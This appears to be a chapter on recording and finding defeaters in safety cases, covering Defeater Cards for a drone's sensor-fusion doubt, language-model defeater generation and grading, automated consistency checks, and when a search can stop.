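A case as large as the one outlined for Wayve, with at least 150 subcases, could collect hundreds of defeaters. By the time one of them matters, the person who raised it may have left the company. *Defeater Cards* proposes a structured record for each defeater, so later readers can see who raised it, why it matters and what the team did about it. Usman Gohar, Robyn Lutz and colleagues at Iowa State University designed the cards. Their main example is a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight and must avoid other aircraft by itself.

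The drone's detect-and-avoid system combines data from a radar, a camera and ADS-B, the radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their positions. One assumption in the safety case is that this combination, called sensor fusion, makes detection more reliable because one sensor can make up for another's errors. The defeater is that the sensors sometimes give conflicting readings. When this happens, the system's confidence in the combined result falls, and the system alternates between "avoid" and "ignore".

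### The drone's card

The card asks what, why, who, when, where and how:

| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Metadata | **Identifier:** BVLOS-DF-01. **Tag:** sensor fusion confidence. **Type:** evidence validity. **Version:** 1.0. **Date:** March 2025. **Status:** open |
| What | **Claim affected:** C3.2, that the system reliably identifies and classifies all nearby airborne hazards. **Description:** partly hidden objects or radar clutter make the sensors disagree, which causes false or missed detections. **Source:** analysis of simulated trials, confirmed by data from test flights in the Arizona desert in 2024 |
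| Why | **Rationale:** if the sensors are badly calibrated, fusion amplifies the errors they share, and the confidence score becomes a poor guide to detection quality. **Assumption:** sensor noise follows the same pattern in every environment. **Severity:** moderate to high, because in two of eight test flights dips in confidence delayed avoidance by more than 1.5 seconds and broke a two-second limit on reacting |
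| Who | **Automated tools:** none. **People:** experts in safety assurance, machine perception and the rules for such flights |
| When | **Trigger:** mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon or partial cloud. **Frequency:** 15% of 100 test missions. **Phase:** operational testing, after the certification prototype |
| Where | **Component:** the fusion layer and the module that estimates confidence. **Context:** daytime flights in mixed visibility |
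| How | **Mitigation:** limit the camera mount's angles so that the camera never points close to the sun. **Reliability:** results from 50 repeated flights in changing light stayed within 95% confidence bands, and agreement with manual labels was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. **Limitation:** not available on every airframe. **Residual risk:** the drone may still miss aircraft, so it needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures such as a quick descent, and several sensors may degrade at once |

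The template also has a space for comments, which the drone's card doesn't use.

The flights are probably hypothetical. The card presents them as real, but *Defeater Cards* calls the card an example and includes no flight data. The numbers are also inconsistent. Two flights in eight is 25%, not 15%, and the card leaves out how the eight flights, the 100 missions and the 50 repeated flights are related. A 1.5-second delay breaks a two-second limit only when added to the system's normal reaction time, which the card omits. The card is a useful example of documentation, but not evidence of how well actual drones avoid other aircraft.

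### From discovery to an open defeater

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the stages a defeater can go through. A defeater begins as an uninvestigated doubt, which is already enough to block the claims above it. In the drone's case, the doubt arose when the team noticed the dips in simulation, and the test flights then sustained it.

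The card's proposed change to the drone is to keep the camera away from the sun, but the defeater is still marked "open". That status seems right, because glare is only one of the causes listed, and moving the camera would not address clouds or radar clutter.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain the logic with an electric light that an electrician has installed. The case shows that the bulb, switch and wiring all work. Somebody objects that any of the three could soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has investigated how long the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater still blocks the case. The drone team would likewise have to deal with every cause of the dips before it could refute the defeater.

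The card also combines two different problems. The system can detect a disagreement between sensors because confidence falls, but sensors that share an error may agree on the wrong answer with high confidence, which gives no warning. A shared calibration error would need a different solution from glare, so it should have its own card.

The mitigation needs a card too, because a camera that never points close to the sun can't see an aircraft approaching from that direction. The radar might detect it, and ADS-B would if the aircraft carried a working transmitter, but the drone would have lost one of its three sources of information.

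The evidence in the reliability field shows that the results were consistent and largely matched the manual labels, but it does not show that the dips became rarer. If dips affected 15% of flights before the change, 19 flights in similar light without a dip would be reasonable evidence of an improvement, since the chance of that at the old rate is about 5% (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The claim would also have to change, because a system with an admitted risk of missing aircraft can't support the claim that it identifies all nearby hazards. The team could limit the claim to, for example, a stated detection rate when the sun is well above the horizon and the sky is clear. This limit is important given the assumption about sensor noise, because noise that changes with the environment is a form of distribution shift. With the limit in place, the drone would need a way to recognise poor conditions and a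 rule against flying in them.

After such changes, Bloomfield and colleagues would mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as commentary. An old objection can be hard to understand once the case has changed, so they recommend adding a description of the original problem and its solution. The drone's card lists the remaining risk but includes no estimate of its likelihood or impact, so the team couldn't yet accept it as a residual doubt.

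### How the cards were made, and the lessons

To design the template, the Iowa State team reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and on documentation in related fields. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and reconciled their differences. From this review, the team derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The criteria cover the defeater's origin, how outsiders can audit it, its justification and scope, the quality of the response, and the debate about it.

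The team refined the template by applying it to the drone and to a circuit made of DNA strands, meant to detect the order in which its inputs arrive. The DNA card is marked "mitigated". After changes to the strands and their concentrations, the circuit's signals came within 5% of their predicted timing, although the card still lists sensitivity to temperature as a residual risk. The team published twelve more cards, from seven systems.

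The team reports that users wrote cards that reviewers could understand, but it hasn't run a user study, so the lessons come from its own experience. One lesson is that several published defeaters are so general that they amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Each card requires a trigger and a component, which forces the person writing it to be more specific and can reveal how little the developers know about the conditions of use. The team recommends trying the cards first on systems that change often and have separate developers and maintainers, because the maintainers can't rely on remembering why somebody raised a doubt.

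Thorough documentation also takes time. The template has 24 fields, so 300 defeaters would mean 7,200 entries to write and keep up to date. A team might reasonably reserve full cards for defeaters that threaten important claims.

A full card can also leave out something important. The 16 criteria include a way to monitor unresolved defeaters, a trigger for re-evaluating them, and a record of challenges and replies. The drone's card has none of these, even though its defeater is unresolved. A reviewer could miss the omissions because nearly every field is filled in.

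The team also warns of "defeater hacking", which means choosing or omitting defeaters to make a case look stronger than it is. For example, a company could write fifty careful cards about minor doubts and none about its training data.

### Asking a language model for defeaters

In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby hoped that automation would help search for defeaters. So far, people have done most of the searching, as in the Adelard workshops. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) was an early experiment in finding defeaters with a language model. It used GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models.

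They tested it on two safety cases for which they already had lists of defeaters. One, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage by its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. They prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and list all the unique defeaters for a claim. They gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the system.

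Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the existing lists. The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, fewer than 15%. The two researchers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

Most of the missed defeaters were objections to an assumption hidden in a claim. One CERN claim rested on the assumption that a particular 10 MHz signal was the right one to monitor. The human analysts had objected that the system might mistake another signal of similar frequency for it, but the model missed this objection. This weakness is serious because the objection on the drone's card is to the same kind of assumption, that more sensors make detection more reliable.

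When the researchers asked repeatedly for more defeaters in the battery case, the model produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked:

- a failed component drains the battery;
- an outside emergency prolongs the flight;
- the drone misses a waypoint and has to go back;
- attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use extra power;
- the drone repeatedly has to dodge something, such as attacking birds.

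These are useful, but all are things that could go wrong with the drone rather than flaws in the argument. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many, so it is unclear how long an analyst would spend sorting through them.

According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most research on language models and safety cases has focused on writing cases or finding defeaters, and nobody had previously used the models to automate reviewing a case. If a model can produce a hundred defeaters in a minute, deciding which ones deserve attention takes longer than finding them.

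### Can a program grade the results?

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate that decision. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier experiment. Of these, 75 concerned adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and 97 concerned the CERN protection system. The prompts had used background information, generic doubts, or challenges specific to the context. Viger (2025) presented the earlier experiment's results to software certification specialists in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*.

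Each defeater was supposed to state what the flaw was, where it was in the case, and why it mattered. Two reviewers, working with domain experts, had scored each part from 0 (missing or unsuitable) to 2 (specific and reasonable). Their agreement, measured by kappa, was much lower than in *CoDefeater*:

| Safety case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
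| CERN protection system | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For the "why" scores on cruise control, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave the top score to most of the defeaters, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, which makes kappa slightly negative.

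*CoDefeater* asked people whether two sentences expressed the same doubt, while this study asked them whether a doubt was specific and reasonable. The second judgment depends more on the reviewer's knowledge and standards, so a company that uses experts to filter machine-generated defeaters should expect them to disagree about which to keep.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the "what" and "why" scores. They used the language model BERT to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. A second stage added information about the safety case, such as whether the defeater referred to a specific claim and how similar its wording was to that claim. They trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike, then tested them on those the reviewers had scored differently.

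The reported average F1 score is 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. But this calculation appears to count the classifier's answer as correct if it matches either reviewer's, which is easy when the reviewers disagree. Measured against each reviewer separately, the classifier's F1 scores were between 0.43 and 0.69.

The classifier also gave the top score in 169 of its 184 ratings. On the CERN defeaters, one reviewer gave the "what" part the top score in 42 of 50 cases. A program that gave everything the top score would therefore have matched at least one reviewer on that part at least 84% of the time. The method may have learned little more than that most of these defeaters scored well.

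Rohlinger and colleagues say the classifier improved agreement by about 40%, because its kappa with each reviewer was mostly higher than the reviewers' kappa with each other. But they chose the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed on them, so almost any consistent set of scores would have looked better. On the "why" scores, the classifier's agreement with the reviewers was close to chance.

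Even a better classifier would grade how well a defeater is written rather than whether it is true. One of the cruise-control defeaters is the objection that nobody has analysed how the radar and its machine learning work inside. A reviewer scored it 1 for a vague description of the flaw and 0 for failing to identify a particular claim. Yet the team should investigate a doubt about an opaque learned component first, and a program that discarded low-scoring defeaters could remove it.

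### Consistency checks on a drone's safety case

Software can more reliably check whether the parts of a case fit together. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) developed such checks for Assurance 2.0 in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. The case's author breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. For example, in "the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is "fit for purpose". A tool converts the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning engine tests it against rules.

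The checks can find:

- **Unresolved defeaters** that prevent the top claim from following.
- **Contradictions**, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" about the same software.
- **Missing support**, for example when a claim about testing lacks evidence of how much of the code the tests covered.
- **Incomplete sets**, where a property holds for some items in a group but not all.
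- **Misused templates**, where the case doesn't supply the evidence that a template requires, or combines templates that conflict.

In the case for Tim's driving, such a check could flag a conflict between a friend's testimonial that mentions a minor accident and a claim that he has had none. The author would first have to write a rule defining such statements as conflicting.

The researchers demonstrated the checks on a case for ArduCopter, open-source software that controls a drone on surveillance flights within a set area. According to *CLARISSA*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, the case uses four reusable templates and has three main branches, which are arguments that the developers defined the right behaviour, that the software implements it correctly, and that the software has no unacceptable effects. The paper calls the case large but doesn't give the number of claims or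 defeaters. Most of the defeaters concerned weak justifications or missing evidence. In one demonstration, the program found that the case didn't show that the security assessment was complete.

These checks can't establish whether a dataset represents the world, because the program treats each item of evidence as a fact. If an engineer enters "test images represent daytime flights", the program can check that other claims use the same environment, but not that the images match real daytime flights. It also checks completeness only against lists that the team wrote, so a case without any tests in glare would pass if nobody had listed glare as a condition. Once glare is listed, the program could point out the missing tests. The checks are therefore a good way to make sure that a team addresses the issues it has already identified.

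### When can a team stop looking?

A team that has resolved 300 defeaters may still have missed an important one. Finding another 50 wouldn't show that the list is complete, and if new ones are still easy to find, it might even suggest that more remain.

Varadarajan and colleagues say that the "stopping rule" in Assurance 2.0 is indefeasible soundness, which requires the team to be confident that it has thought of everything. This describes the goal but doesn't help the team recognise when it has reached it. In Rushby's more realistic version, nobody can imagine information that would change the judgement. He treats this as a test of whether a belief is justified, not whether it is true. But a team may find it hard to imagine problems simply because it has little experience of drones.

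Some methods let an author stop searching a branch for defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing reasons for doubt, the author can close a branch with a marker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a marker called "Is OK", used when a step's premise is logically equivalent to its conclusion. That equivalence is a sound reason to stop questioning the step's logic. The marker can't close the branch about the drone's sensors, because no test result is logically equivalent to a claim about future flights.

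*Defeater Cards* suggests formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and failure histories, and assessment by outsiders. Formal criteria depend on a list, as the ArduCopter checks do. Logs are a good source of doubts that nobody imagined, but they contain only what the system or its operators noticed, so a drone that fails to detect a passing aircraft may record an uneventful flight. Outsiders are more likely to question a team's assumptions, but they may share its blind spots if they come from the same industry and use the same hazard lists.

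The CLARISSA tools can also add known defeaters automatically when an author uses a template. This should keep teams that use an established method, such as code testing, from repeating old mistakes. For a new kind of learned sensor, the tools would have few known defeaters to add until somebody had recorded the sensor's failures.

A team could estimate how many defeaters it has missed by running two separate searches, as biologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice. Suppose the developers find 40 defeaters, an outside group finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The outside group found half of the developers' defeaters, which suggests that its 30 are about half of all defeaters, for a total of about 60. The two lists contain 50 different defeaters, so about 10 would still be missing.

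The estimate works only if the searches are independent and the defeaters are about equally easy to find. If both groups overlook hidden assumptions, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Using a language model for one search may not help, since GPT-3.5 found most of what the analysts had found but tended to miss hidden assumptions. The estimate is more useful as a warning, because two careful searches with little overlap would be strong evidence that the team should keep searching.

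The team can also state in the case how uncertain it is about the search. Varadarajan and colleagues favour a cautious calculation in which the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about its subclaims and side-claim. Suppose a claim has eight subclaims, each with a doubt of 0.5%, and a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, with a doubt of 5%. The doubt about the claim is then 9%. Halving the doubt about all eight subclaims would reduce it to 7%, while halving the doubt about completeness would reduce it to 6.5%. The calculation shows where more work would help most, but it still depends on somebody's judgement that the doubt about completeness is 5%.

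The team can't know that its search for defeaters before deployment was complete, so it needs a way to continue searching afterwards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a quick process for investigating doubts that appear after deployment, starting with the most significant. For the drone, this could mean logging every dip in confidence, checking a sample of flights against an independent record of nearby aircraft, and deciding in advance what would reopen the case. If all three sensors miss even one aircraft, the team should stop flights in similar conditions until it has found out why.
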